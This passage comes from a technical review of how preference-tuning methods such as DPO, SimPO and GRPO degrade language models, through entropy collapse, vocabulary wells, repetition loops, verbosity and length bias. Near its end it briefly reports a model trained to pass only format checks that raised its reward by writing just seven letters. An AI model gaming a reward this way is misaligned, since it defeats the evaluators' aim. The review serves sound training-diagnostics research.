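Even together, top-3 mass and entropy can miss a change in which tokens are most likely. Suppose that in the narrowing example the 0.90 had gone to E, the least likely token at the start, instead of A, with the other four tokens sharing the rest in the same way. The top-3 mass would still be 0.98 and the entropy 0.34, but the mass on the three tokens that were most likely at the start would have dropped from 0.85 to 0.09.

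The top-10 measure from Li and colleagues uses a fixed list of tokens taken from the base model, which may be why it tracked the win rate so well across 17 runs. The share of displaced probability that went to the listed tokens was 0.77 for ordinary DPO, 0.02 for a run that collapsed onto a single token, and 0.04 for SimPO, so the measure detected both narrowing and flattening. In the SimPO runs that started from an SFT model, the share fell from 0.67 after three passes to 0.46 after nine, and the win rate also fell.

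That measure has no obvious cut-off either. Two of the runs from the same base model had shares of 0.42 and 0.45, but the Skywork reward model scored their answers higher on 20% and 52% of prompts, respectively.

Averages can also hide large changes at a few positions. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) reports that DPO changed the log-probability of most tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that lost the most in each answer typically lost about 10. Average entropy could hide changes in the same way. If three positions in a 300-token answer go from four equally likely tokens to complete certainty, the average falls by only 0.014 nats. When the text is fixed, a program can log the largest change at any position as well as the average.

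### Why online reinforcement learning is different

Much of the recent research on entropy concerns online reinforcement learning, where the policy generates the answers it trains on. Training makes successful answers more likely, so the next batch contains more answers like them and the policy samples fewer alternatives. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), this feedback loop reduced a search agent's entropy from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps.

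The loop can also cut off the learning signal. GRPO, a common online method, has the policy write a group of answers to each prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected variance of those rewards as

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

where p is the chance that an answer is correct and g is the number of answers in the group. With eight answers, the variance is 0.22 when half are correct on average and 0.009 when 1% are. In the second case nearly every group fails completely, which leaves nothing to compare. An offline run always has a better and a worse answer in each pair, however narrow the policy becomes. It narrows through the squeezing effect that Ren describes.

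In online training, by contrast, a fall in entropy often accompanies better performance. *No Free Lunch* (2025) quotes an empirical formula for this, R = −a·exp(H) + b, where R is performance and H is entropy. Under this formula, performance reaches its maximum of b − a when entropy falls to zero. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that runs did worse when entropy collapsed early, but that a difference in entropy confined to the last few steps had little effect.

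In online training, lower entropy also tends to go with more uniform answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.89 between entropy and the variety of phrases in GRPO runs with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the offline DPO runs with Command R, variety kept growing as entropy fell. An entropy threshold from online training would therefore be a poor guide to an offline run.

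The evidence on rising entropy may transfer better to preference tuning. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) found that entropy rose sharply as rewards began to collapse, in both models and on both datasets it tested. It counts a run as collapsing when the reward drops by more than half within 50 steps and stays that low for at least ten steps. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) traces a similar rise in agents to a problem that also occurs in DPO. Lowering the probability of failed attempts also lowers the probability of similar successful ones, so the distribution flattens and the agent produces more degenerate output.

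These results also suggest caution about another proposal from Shi and colleagues, adding a loss term that keeps entropy from falling too far. When *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) tested an entropy term in online training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps.

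## What comes before repetition and collapsed text?

Two changes can come before repetition, and a program can measure both before the text collapses. In one, a single token's score rises at every position until that token crowds out the others. Researchers have seen this mainly with losses that average log-probabilities per token, and not with ordinary DPO. In the other, the model becomes less likely to end its answer, so it starts to loop. This has happened with ordinary DPO. The evidence for each change comes mostly from one study.

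### A shift shared by both answers

Li and colleagues, who found that better-ranking runs tended to produce worse answers, also worked out how some of those runs collapse. At each position, a language model condenses the text so far into a vector called the final hidden state. A token's logit is the dot product of this state and the token's own vector in the last layer. If training adds the same vector to the hidden state at every position, each token's logit changes by an amount that doesn't depend on the position or the prompt.

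To look for such a vector, they ran the trained model and its base model over the same 80 rejected answers with teacher forcing, and averaged the difference between their hidden states. They call this average the common-mode offset. In each of six runs, they also computed the offset separately for each of 900 rejected answers, and these offsets pointed in almost the same direction (the median cosine similarity with their mean was above 0.97, where 1 means identical directions). The offsets for chosen and rejected answers also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.996.

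A shift that affects the chosen and rejected answers almost equally mostly cancels out of the margin, so a loss that depends only on the margin hardly changes. In a Llama-2 run on driving data, the offset alone lowered the log-probability of the chosen answers by 65.1 nats per token and that of the rejected answers by 65.2.

The offset does visible damage once it raises some token's score above that of the base model's top token. Let m be the base gap, which is how far the top token outscores the rising token in the base model, and let g be how much the offset raises the rising token relative to the top token. The dose is g/m. The table assumes a base gap of 20 nats and ignores all tokens except these two.

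| Gain g (nats) | Dose | Probability of the rising token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| 18 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 22 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

At a dose of 0.5, the token would appear about once in 22,000 positions, and nobody reading samples would notice it. Another 12 nats make it dominate the output. Li and colleagues call this state a vocabulary well. It differs from squeezing, which favors tokens that were already likely, because the base model typically scored these tokens 17 to 39 nats below its top-scoring token. Most wells on driving data were rare tokens with unusually long vectors, so the same offset gives them a larger dot product. On UltraFeedback, however, Llama-2 collapsed onto the ordinary token "Conf".

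### Seventeen base models

The driving data contain 5,383 lists of four answers, ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on these lists with the per-token ranking loss, which produced the near-perfect ranking and repetitive samples described earlier. Within 504 steps, "textt", a token far down the base model's probability ranking, had gained 89% of the probability that other tokens lost.

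They repeated the experiment on 16 other base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a run as collapsed if one token took most of the lost probability, even when most of the text still looked normal, as in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where only about 8% of samples were degenerate. Fourteen of the 17 models, including the original, collapsed. Six did so within the usual three passes over the data, and the other eight in runs three or six times as long. Twelve settled on a single token, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B cycled through forms of "collision" and "crash".

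Two of the three exceptions, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3-mini, trained for at most three times the normal budget and might have collapsed later. Llama-3.2-3B is a clearer exception because its samples were still nearly as fluent as the base model's after six times the normal budget, even though its rejected answers had lost over 30 nats per token. Its median dose for the token "e" had reached 2.75, so a dose above one doesn't guarantee collapse. But a dose above one does seem necessary, because in 510 snapshots taken during training, no well led at a majority of positions while its median dose was below one.

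The offset could still have been a by-product of collapse, so Li and colleagues manipulated it directly. Adding it to the base model's hidden states made the well token the top prediction at nearly every position in the rejected answers, while adding only the position-specific remainder of the change rarely did. When they added the offset to an untrained base model as it generated text, the well token dominated the output on every held-out prompt. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect. In the Llama-2 driving run, subtracting the offset during training from the hidden states used to score rejected answers prevented the well.

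They also repaired a collapsed model by subtracting half of the offset's effect on the logits, which cut the share of degenerate answers to 60 prompts from 100% to 0%. Suppressing only the well token left 22% of answers degenerate, because the model began repeating a rare Cyrillic token instead. Banning the repeated token is therefore not a reliable fix.

These experiments are strong evidence that the offset causes wells, but not that it causes all the bad writing in these runs. On UltraFeedback, even with the offset hidden from the loss, the trained model's answers scored higher than the base model's on only 20% of prompts, according to the Skywork reward model.

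### How far each loss pushes

In a logistic loss, a pair has almost no weight left once its margin, scaled by β, reaches 5. Li and colleagues convert this stopping point into nats per token and call it the loss's demand. For their per-token ranking loss β is 0.12. SimPO has a β of 2.5 and adds a target margin of 1. DPO, with β at 0.1, sums over the whole answer, and their answers average 182 tokens:

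$$\text{per-token ranking: } \frac{5}{0.12}\approx 42 \qquad \text{SimPO: } \frac{5}{2.5}+\frac{1}{2.5}=2.4 \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{5}{0.1\times 182}\approx 0.3$$

The median base gap was 17.5 nats at the positions measured on UltraFeedback. The per-token loss keeps pushing well past that, while DPO stops at a small fraction of it.

The next table shows results on UltraFeedback after three passes (the usual number) and after nine. Each run starts from Llama-2-7B unless the table lists another model. "Degenerate" means repetitive or nearly empty.

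| Loss | Demand (nats per token) | Dose, 3 passes | Degenerate, 3 passes | Dose, 9 passes | Degenerate, 9 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | – | – |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 4.53 | 99% |
| SimPO, adapter | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 0.53 | 28% |
| SimPO, all weights | 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 1.29 | 80% |
| SimPO, all weights, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 | 0.52 | 30% | 1.30 | 86% |
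| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3.0 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 0.19 | 0% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 0.12 | 1% |

DPO did not collapse at either budget. Its reference model can't be the reason, because adding a reference model to the per-token loss had almost no effect. Starting from an SFT model may help SimPO, but SFT widened the base gaps of likely well tokens by at most 22%, so Li and colleagues expect it to delay a well rather than prevent one.

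They credit DPO's low demand, but that is probably only part of the explanation. They also tried DPO with β as low as 0.0003, which gives a demand of about 92 nats per token. One token gradually took a larger share of the lost probability, but the dose never exceeded 1. Summing log-probabilities over tokens, rather than averaging them, may also offer some protection. Suppose a shift lowers every token's log-probability by 2 nats. A 200-token chosen answer then loses 400 nats and a 100-token rejected answer loses 200, so the margin of a summed loss changes by 200 nats. With per-token averages, both answers lose 2 nats and the margin stays the same.

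The formula also suggests that DPO is riskier on short answers. With β at 0.1 and one-token answers, the demand is 50 nats. This is consistent with *Antislop* (2025), which used single-token pairs to train gemma-3-12b out of overused wording. With DPO, the model degraded substantially once preference accuracy passed about 40%. Raising β to 1.0, which by this formula cuts the demand to 5 nats, reduced the damage but made the training 15.9% less effective at suppressing the banned wording. An alternative, final token preference optimization (FTPO), switches off the training signal once the chosen token leads by a set margin, and it reached nearly 100% accuracy with minimal degradation.

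Developers have since adopted FTPO. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six open Arabic-centric models based on the K2 Horizon models. It reports that the K2 Horizon developers ran a short FTPO stage on their smaller models to remove degenerate repetition. The Jais 3 developers use FTPO between SFT and reinforcement learning.

### How early the offset gives warning

For nine of the collapsing models, Li and colleagues had snapshots from every 50 steps. In seven of them, before the future well token took over, it was already among the eight tokens that the offset lifted most, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. Accuracy on held-out rankings had leveled off long before the takeover and gave no warning of it. The token went from leading at under 10% of positions to leading at most of them within 100 to 300 steps.

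This check needs no generated text. A short script runs the current and starting models over about 80 answers, averages the difference between their hidden states, and multiplies that average by the last layer's matrix. TRL users would have to write the script themselves.

Using this result to predict collapse during a run is harder, because Li and colleagues read these lead times from completed runs and so knew which token to look for. Even a healthy run's offset has eight most-lifted tokens, so a token's presence on that list is weak evidence of collapse. The offset's length is no more reliable, because SimPO's offset after three passes was longer than that of the collapsed per-token run.

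The size of the largest boost looks more promising. On UltraFeedback, SimPO lifted its leading tokens by about 18 nats in the nine-pass runs that collapsed, but by no more than 4.3 nats in the nine-pass run from an SFT model, which did not collapse. SFT alone on the driving data also produced an offset, but lifted no token by more than 3.4 nats. A limit between 4.3 and 18 nats would have separated the runs that collapsed from those that did not, though nobody has tested such a limit on new runs. An alarm based on the dose would have been wrong about Llama-3.2-3B.

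When Li and colleagues trained all of Llama-2's weights, two runs collapsed after the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far reached about the same value. From this they predicted that a third run would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250. A team that retrains the same model with the same loss and data could use a pilot run to predict when later runs will collapse.

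### Remedies that leave the well in place

Keeping the chosen answer's log-probability from falling does not reliably prevent a well. Li and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on Llama-2, using the driving data and three times the normal budget. The three were a likelihood term, DPO-Positive, and N-DPO, a method from Im, Danieli and colleagues that keeps length-adjusted log-probabilities close to the reference model's. In all three runs, 71% to 81% of the lost probability still went to one token.

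The run with the likelihood term looked healthy because only 2% of its samples were degenerate. But such a term can push the well past the end of the desired answer, to positions where the term has no effect and that short samples never reach. On UltraFeedback with the normal budget, though, the same kind of term gave good results, and the Skywork reward model scored the trained model's answers higher on 64% of prompts.

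A penalty on the overall size of the logits, known as a z-loss, also failed. It shrank their scale 2.5-fold, but the well still took 65% to 66% of the lost probability, compared with 74% without the penalty. Hiding the offset from the loss and also penalizing its length, its largest boosts or both worked on four base models. No token then took more than 20% of the lost probability, and those that took the most were ordinary ones such as the period. Ranking accuracy barely fell, but up to 12% of samples were still degenerate. Developers who use ordinary DPO on long answers have little reason to add these penalties.

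### A weaker end-of-text signal

A model ends an answer by producing an end-of-text token. If that token becomes less likely, the model keeps writing after the answer is complete. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, saw this in models that hold therapeutic conversations with autistic children. To train the models to stop agreeing with children's mistakes, they built 912 preference pairs in Chinese whose two answers differed by only a few words. They compared DPO with their own method, TD-DPO, starting from an SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B. TD-DPO doubles the weight of the differing tokens in the rejected answer and halves the weight of the shared ones.

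| | SFT | DPO | TD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that avoid agreeing with mistakes | 58% | 87% | 92% |
| Mean length (tokens) | 9.54 | 17.76 | 7.75 |
| Answers of 30 tokens or more | 2.20% | 10.44% | 0.55% |
| Repeated four-token sequences | 0.98% | 4.13% | 0.33% |
| Distinct two-token sequences | 97.04% | 90.90% | 97.80% |

DPO produced the intended behavior but also damaged the writing. In one example, the model corrected a child who said that excavators have wings, then kept repeating a question about what type of machine it was.

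To find the cause, Lai and colleagues fed each model the reference answers with teacher forcing and recorded the probability of the end-of-text token right after the last word. This probability was substantially lower after DPO than after SFT, and stayed lower as the models wrote up to 16 more tokens. TD-DPO kept it close to the SFT level. A drop in this probability can make long outputs much more common. A model that stops at the end of each sentence with probability 0.95 almost never reaches a fifth sentence, but with probability 0.5 it does so about 6% of the time.

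Lai and colleagues link the change to drift on the tokens that both answers share. DPO and TD-DPO changed the log-probabilities of the differing tokens by similar amounts, but DPO changed those of the shared tokens more. When the researchers applied their weights to the chosen answer instead, drift on the shared tokens grew and the repetition rate rose to 5.28%. The similarity of the answers can't be the whole cause, because DPO's repetition rate was slightly higher, at 4.57%, with pairs that GPT-4.1 had rewritten more freely.

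Logging the probability of the end-of-text token adds little compute, because the trainer already calculates it for every chosen answer that ends with that token. Nobody has shown that it gives early warning, since Lai and colleagues measured it only in finished models. Their runs also lasted only about 86 steps (three passes over 912 pairs in batches of 32), so a check every 100 steps would have missed the whole run.

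DPO can also improve stopping. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that DPO cut the share of benchmark answers that ran into the token limit from 24.9% to 12.5%. The SFT model had often failed to finish its reasoning, and DPO partly fixed this.

Developers can also target repetition directly by using repetitive samples as the rejected answers. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) tried this, but a run with only 218 pairs and 28 steps made repetition worse. Pairwise accuracy in that run was 0.375, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so an ordinary training metric did show a problem here.

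### Why a loop keeps going

Once a loop starts, each repetition makes the next one more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Learning to Break the Loop* by repeatedly pasting the same sentence into a model's context. After one earlier copy, more than 90% of the sentence's tokens had become more probable, and the probabilities kept rising with further copies before leveling off.

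Common sampling settings can then make a repetition loop permanent. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 0.9. Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that a loop becomes inescapable at this setting when every token in it has a probability of at least 0.9. Suppose a 20-token sentence has reached 0.99 per token. Under unrestricted sampling, the model repeats it once more with probability 0.99^20 = 0.82, and ten more times with probability 0.13. Under top-p at 0.9, both probabilities are exactly one. Across eleven open models, the number of repetitions before half of the test sentences became inescapable loops ranged from 5 to 71.

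A pipeline could test every checkpoint for a tendency to loop. Teacher forcing on ordinary text can't reveal this tendency, but a developer can repeat a sentence five or ten times in the input and measure, in one forward pass, the probability that the model assigns to another copy. Chen and Wang measured finished models, so we don't yet know whether this probability rises during a preference-tuning run that is going wrong.

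### Counting repetition in samples

The usual repetition measures count n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens:

$$\text{repetition rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{unique } n\text{-grams}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams}}, \qquad \text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{unique } n\text{-grams}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams}}$$

For the same n, the two measures contain the same information. If a model writes a sentence of ten different tokens four times, the answer has 37 four-token sequences, of which only 10 are unique, so the repetition rate is 73%. The rise in the average rate from 0.98% to 4.13% in the autism experiment could mean that every answer became slightly repetitive or that about 4% turned into loops like this one, so a pipeline should also report the share of answers above some limit. Long answers naturally reuse more short sequences, so it helps to compare texts of the same length.

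*One Byte, One Token* uses working limits for the repetition rate of eight-token sequences. It treats a sample as clean at 3% or less, if the sample also passes several other checks, and as bad at 10% or more. Before collecting samples, the team switched off the safeguard that interrupts loops, because it would have hidden the repetition. Chen and Wang use a stricter definition, counting a loop only when a sequence of at least four tokens repeats at least five times in a row and the repeats cover at least 60 tokens. That definition suits long outputs but would miss most loops in answers as short as those in the autism experiment.

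The truncation rate, the share of answers that reach the token limit, is even simpler to compute. It catches any kind of loop, but it also counts good answers that needed more tokens, so a developer has to read some of the truncated answers.

All these rates depend on the prompts and the sampling settings. With each developer's recommended settings, Chen and Wang found loops in 7% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to prose prompts and in 16% of its answers to prompts for structured output such as JSON and tables. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 0% and 21%. On the structured prompts, 54 of Llama's 360 answers looped until they hit the length limit, but none did when Chen and Wang raised the temperature to 1 and turned off sampling truncation. A developer who changes the sampling settings between two checkpoints could easily mistake the resulting difference in loop rates for a change in the model.

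### Collapsed text that doesn't repeat

Repetition counts miss several kinds of collapse. Gemma-2-9B scored 0% on the standard measures used by Li and colleagues, but forms of one word dominated 11 of their 12 saved samples. Other models kept producing new variations, such as ever longer code paths, or collapsed only after the visible answer had ended. Counting word stems catches repeated forms of one word, and letting some samples run past their normal end can expose collapse after the answer.

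Word salad, such as the strings of unrelated words that the base model produced after SimPO training, contains little repetition. After three passes, only 0.7% of those samples were repetitive or nearly empty. A better measure is how improbable the samples are under the starting model, expressed as the average negative log-probability per token. Samples from the damaged SimPO models scored 3.1 to 4.3 nats, compared with about 0.6 for the base model's own samples.

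The same measure detected the decline in the SimPO runs that started from an SFT model. Between three and nine passes, the score rose from 1.35 to 3.86 nats as the answers went from better than the SFT model's to worse. The share of samples flagged as degenerate by the repetition measures fell from 1.3% to zero. A developer who estimates the KL divergence from samples already has the log-probabilities needed to compute this score.

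An alarm needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because repeated text is easy to predict and the runs that collapsed into repetition had unusually low scores. A set of samples that mixes repetitive text with incoherent text could have a normal average, so it helps to check the scores of individual answers. A high score isn't always bad, since a model that has learned a new style or language will also produce text that is improbable under its starting version.

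## What comes before verbosity?

The training log may contain no warning sign before answers grow longer. In one well-documented run, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Before training, a developer can check whether the data and the loss favor long answers. Once training starts, the best signal is the length of the policy's own answers, measured from the earliest checkpoints.

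### Two sources of extra length

If the chosen answers in the preference data are usually longer than the rejected ones, the model can learn that longer is better. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) measured this length gap in pairs where a larger model wrote the chosen answer and a smaller one wrote the rejected answer. With Qwen3 models of 32 and 0.6 billion parameters, much like the pairing behind Olmo 3, the chosen answer was longer in 81% of pairs, and the median difference was 524 characters. With two Gemma 2 models, it was longer in 87% of pairs. With OLMo 2 models, it was longer in only 44% to 48%, so a developer has to measure the gap for each dataset.

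The other source is the loss, because DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.05 nats, making each token about 5% more likely, a 400-token chosen answer gains 20 nats and a 200-token rejected answer gains 10. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (20 − 10) = 1.0, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, although the model has learned nothing about what makes an answer good. With a loss that averages over tokens, as noted in the previous section, this shift leaves the margin unchanged.

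A model can favor tokens that are more common in long answers, such as those that open another paragraph, but it can't make every token more likely. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO's gradient encourages verbosity when chosen answers are systematically longer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that modifying DPO's loss to make it less sensitive to length shortened outputs by 10% to 40%.

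### A small gap in the data, twice the length in the output

A small difference in length between chosen and rejected answers can lead to a much larger increase in the length of a model's answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogues, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summaries. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the data. Lower values of β gave longer answers.

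The early doubling came in the first tenth of a pass, in a two-pass run on the dialogues with β at 0.1. The win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked in the same period. After that, only the length and the KL divergence kept rising.

DPO can overshoot like this because it pushes the model along the difference between the two answers and doesn't stop at the chosen one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues demonstrated this with bold section headings in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). Their Llama model averaged 5.9 headings per answer before this training. In each training pair, the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two. SFT on the three-heading answers lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.1. Every pair had the same one-heading difference, so the signal was much more consistent than the length gap in Park and colleagues' data.

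A slight preference for longer answers can greatly increase their length. Suppose a model has a 1 in 80 chance of stopping after each token, so its answers average 80 tokens. If training adds 0.0063 nats per token to each answer's log-probability (before rescaling the probabilities to sum to one), the average doubles to about 160. For the four-token length gap in the dialogue pairs, this adds only 0.025 nats to the difference in log-ratios, or 0.0025 to the margin at a β of 0.1. Real answers don't end at random, but the calculation shows how a change too small to see in the log could double their length.

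### Why length must come from generated text

Park and colleagues also compared the implicit reward with answer length. They found little or no relation on the dataset's answers, but length alone explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward on answers the policy had written. A developer who checked for length bias only in the dataset's fixed pairs would have missed it.

In their Reddit experiments, Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar regression on the policies' own answers to held-out prompts, for each model size and checkpoint. Length explained far more of the reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. It also explained more when the policy had stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features such as length when it has little capacity or is kept close to the reference model.

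That is compatible with the finding that a low β, which lets the policy move further, gives the longest answers. The regression measures how much of the variation in the reward follows length, not how long the answers are. A high β can keep answers short even if length accounts for much of what the model has learned.

Shi and colleagues' results give developers no way to predict output length from the chosen log-probability, so it can't replace measuring length directly. As noted earlier, the correlations between the two were weak and statistically insignificant (−0.11 for the smaller model and +0.20 for the larger). The published p-values imply about 100 data points for the smaller model and 50 for the larger, which is too few to rule out a moderate correlation in the larger one. The correlations also combine three losses, which could hide a relationship within a single run.

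### A production case

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company T-Tech built a mainly Russian-language model for more than 200 internal applications. The team first tried several alignment methods on Qwen3-8B. The table shows scores and mean answer lengths on a public test of hard prompts and on an internal test.

| Training | Public score | Public tokens | Internal score | Internal tokens |
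|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.9 | 1,388 | 54.8 | 308 |
| DPO | 85.1 | 2,064 | 57.4 | 384 |
| DPO, rebalanced pairs | 85.6 | 2,010 | 57.1 | 375 |
| GRPO, length penalty | 82.7 | 1,274 | 59.1 | 362 |
| GRPO, length penalty and stronger KL penalty | 86.0 | 1,220 | 58.3 | 320 |

DPO increased answer length by 49% on the public test, though Tsymboi and colleagues say it "nearly doubled" the length. The increase was 25% on the internal test, so the size of this warning sign depends on the prompts. Rebalancing the training set towards shorter chosen answers made almost no difference.

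They then switched to GRPO, the online method described earlier, with a reward model's score as the only signal. This made the problem worse, because the model began generating extra questions and answering them. They fixed this with a stronger KL penalty and a length penalty based on each answer's length relative to a much larger model's answer to the same prompt. The resulting model scored slightly higher than the DPO model on both tests and used 41% fewer tokens on the public one. Much of DPO's extra text was therefore unnecessary for a good score. The comparison doesn't show that DPO itself needed replacing, since they report no DPO run with a length penalty in the loss.

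### Controlling length in the loss

Park and colleagues' remedy, R-DPO, adds a length term to the margin inside the DPO loss:

$$\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r) + \alpha(|y_c| - |y_r|)$$

Here |y| is an answer's length in tokens and α sets the strength of the correction. A pair whose chosen answer is longer starts with a positive margin, so it affects the policy less. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 0.50 in ordinary DPO. With α at 0.005, the weight is 0.38 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one and 0.62 if it is 100 tokens shorter. With α at 0.02, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88.

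On the dialogues, the R-DPO model improved steadily over two passes. It ended with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, at almost half the length and less than 40% of the KL divergence. When Rafailov and colleagues used the same correction on Reddit summaries, it didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. At small KL divergences, the corrected model did worse than ordinary DPO.

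*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) compared several corrections on MultiPref, a dataset of judgments by 227 human annotators. The paper's own method, BA-DPO, learns an extra number that represents the annotators' shared preference for long answers, so that the policy doesn't have to learn it. SamPO compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

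| Method | Mean tokens | Accuracy gap | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 310 | – | 4.85 |
| R-DPO (α = 0.005) | 317 | −0.038 | 5.73 |
| BA-DPO | 344 | 0.034 | 6.10 |
| DPO | 378 | 0.095 | 6.52 |
| SamPO | 383 | 0.061 | 6.70 |

The accuracy gap is the policy's pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs where one answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the other, minus its accuracy on the remaining pairs. A positive gap suggests the policy uses length to predict the annotators' choices. Ferrara and colleagues interpret R-DPO's negative gap as overcorrection, though they are promoting a competing method.

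This gap is practical to compute as an early warning because it needs only teacher forcing, but a smaller gap doesn't always mean shorter answers. SamPO had a smaller gap than DPO, yet its answers were no shorter, and with a model of 0.5 billion parameters they were 36 tokens longer. The KL divergence per token was also no guide to length, since it was 0.018 for both DPO and BA-DPO even though their answers differed in length.

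Averaging log-probabilities over tokens, as SimPO does, removes the incentive toward length that summing them creates. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that averaging alleviates the length problem. But in the experiments by Li and colleagues, the losses that averaged were the ones that collapsed, so a developer who switches to such a loss needs the checks for collapse described in the previous section.

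Balancing the lengths in the data looks like the weakest control. It barely helped T-Tech, and average length gaps of only 5% to 8% preceded the doubling that Park and colleagues saw. Balanced lengths don't guarantee a good model either. One set of OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length gap but still gave poor results, and *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* suggests formatting differences as a possible reason.

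### When a length penalty creates another problem

Penalizing length can push a model towards another superficial feature. When Ferrara and colleagues used R-DPO at its published strength of 0.02, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers shrank to an average of 138 tokens, less than half the SFT model's average. The share of answers with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, compared with 58% after SFT and 62% after DPO. At the milder setting of 0.005, it was 63%, about the same as with DPO.

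Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a more harmful case in online training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. The penalties shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with written answers. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, didn't change. Without a length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes. Nobody has shown that a mild penalty in offline DPO has the same effect.

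Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere. Measuring several features of the policy's own answers can distinguish them. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to tell which kind it was. A developer who adds a length penalty should therefore track length, formatting, expressed confidence and factual accuracy in generated answers.

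### Telling useful detail from padding

Longer answers are sometimes better, but preference labels can't show which extra text is useful. Ferrara and colleagues prove that a real link between length and quality would explain the labels just as well as a bias towards length shared by all the annotators.

A length-controlled win rate is meant to separate the two. To calculate it, evaluators fit a regression to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one of the inputs, and then predict the win rate without that term. Suppose a model wins 62% of comparisons, which is 0.49 in log-odds, and its longer answers account for 0.40 of that. The length-controlled win rate is then about 52%, so most of the apparent gain came with the extra length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) notes that this correction brings automatic rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote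 on anonymous answers. It also describes a study that attributes the advantage of longer answers mainly to the additional information in them. If that is right, the correction may remove credit for useful detail. The same study proposes comparing answers of similar length instead.

The judge's length bias needs testing too, because it can favor either long or short answers. In the MultiPref comparison above, the reward model ranked the methods exactly in order of length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school math problems, using concise solutions and versions rewritten to be at least two or three times as long. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. A newer model from AllenAI did better with concise solutions (81.2%) than with verbose ones (56.2%). A developer can run the same test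 on their own judge by having a model pad a few dozen good answers without adding content.

Tasks with checkable results give clearer evidence of padding. When Tsymboi and colleagues ran DPO on instruction-following data, answers became about 1.5 times as long but followed no more of the instructions.

The truncation rate and the median help to interpret the mean length. Shi and colleagues stopped answers at 2,048 tokens, which is below the average answer length of T-Tech's DPO model on the public test. That limit would have cut off many of the model's answers and made the measured mean too low. If the mean rises but the median doesn't, a few runaway answers, perhaps loops, are a more likely cause than general padding.

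A length alarm also needs a lower limit. When Tsymboi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO and rewarded answers only for passing automatic format checks, the reward rose while the answers became much shorter. When asked a statistics question and told to answer in lines whose first letters spelled "EXAMPLE", the model wrote only those seven letters.

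## What comes before lost skills and weakened safeguards?

No routine training metric reliably predicts a lost skill or a weakened safeguard. The closest precursor is a fall in the probability that the model assigns to correct answers, which has accompanied losses of factual recall and of some exact-format skills. Researchers found most of the other losses only by testing the behavior directly. Measuring repetition or length would not have helped, because the models still wrote well.

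### Factual recall

In the Command R runs, factual recall improved as the log-probability of the chosen responses rose. Shi and colleagues measured recall with 3,610 questions from NaturalQuestions and 7,993 from TriviaQA, but computed the log-probability on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so a measurement on general chat data tracked a separate skill.

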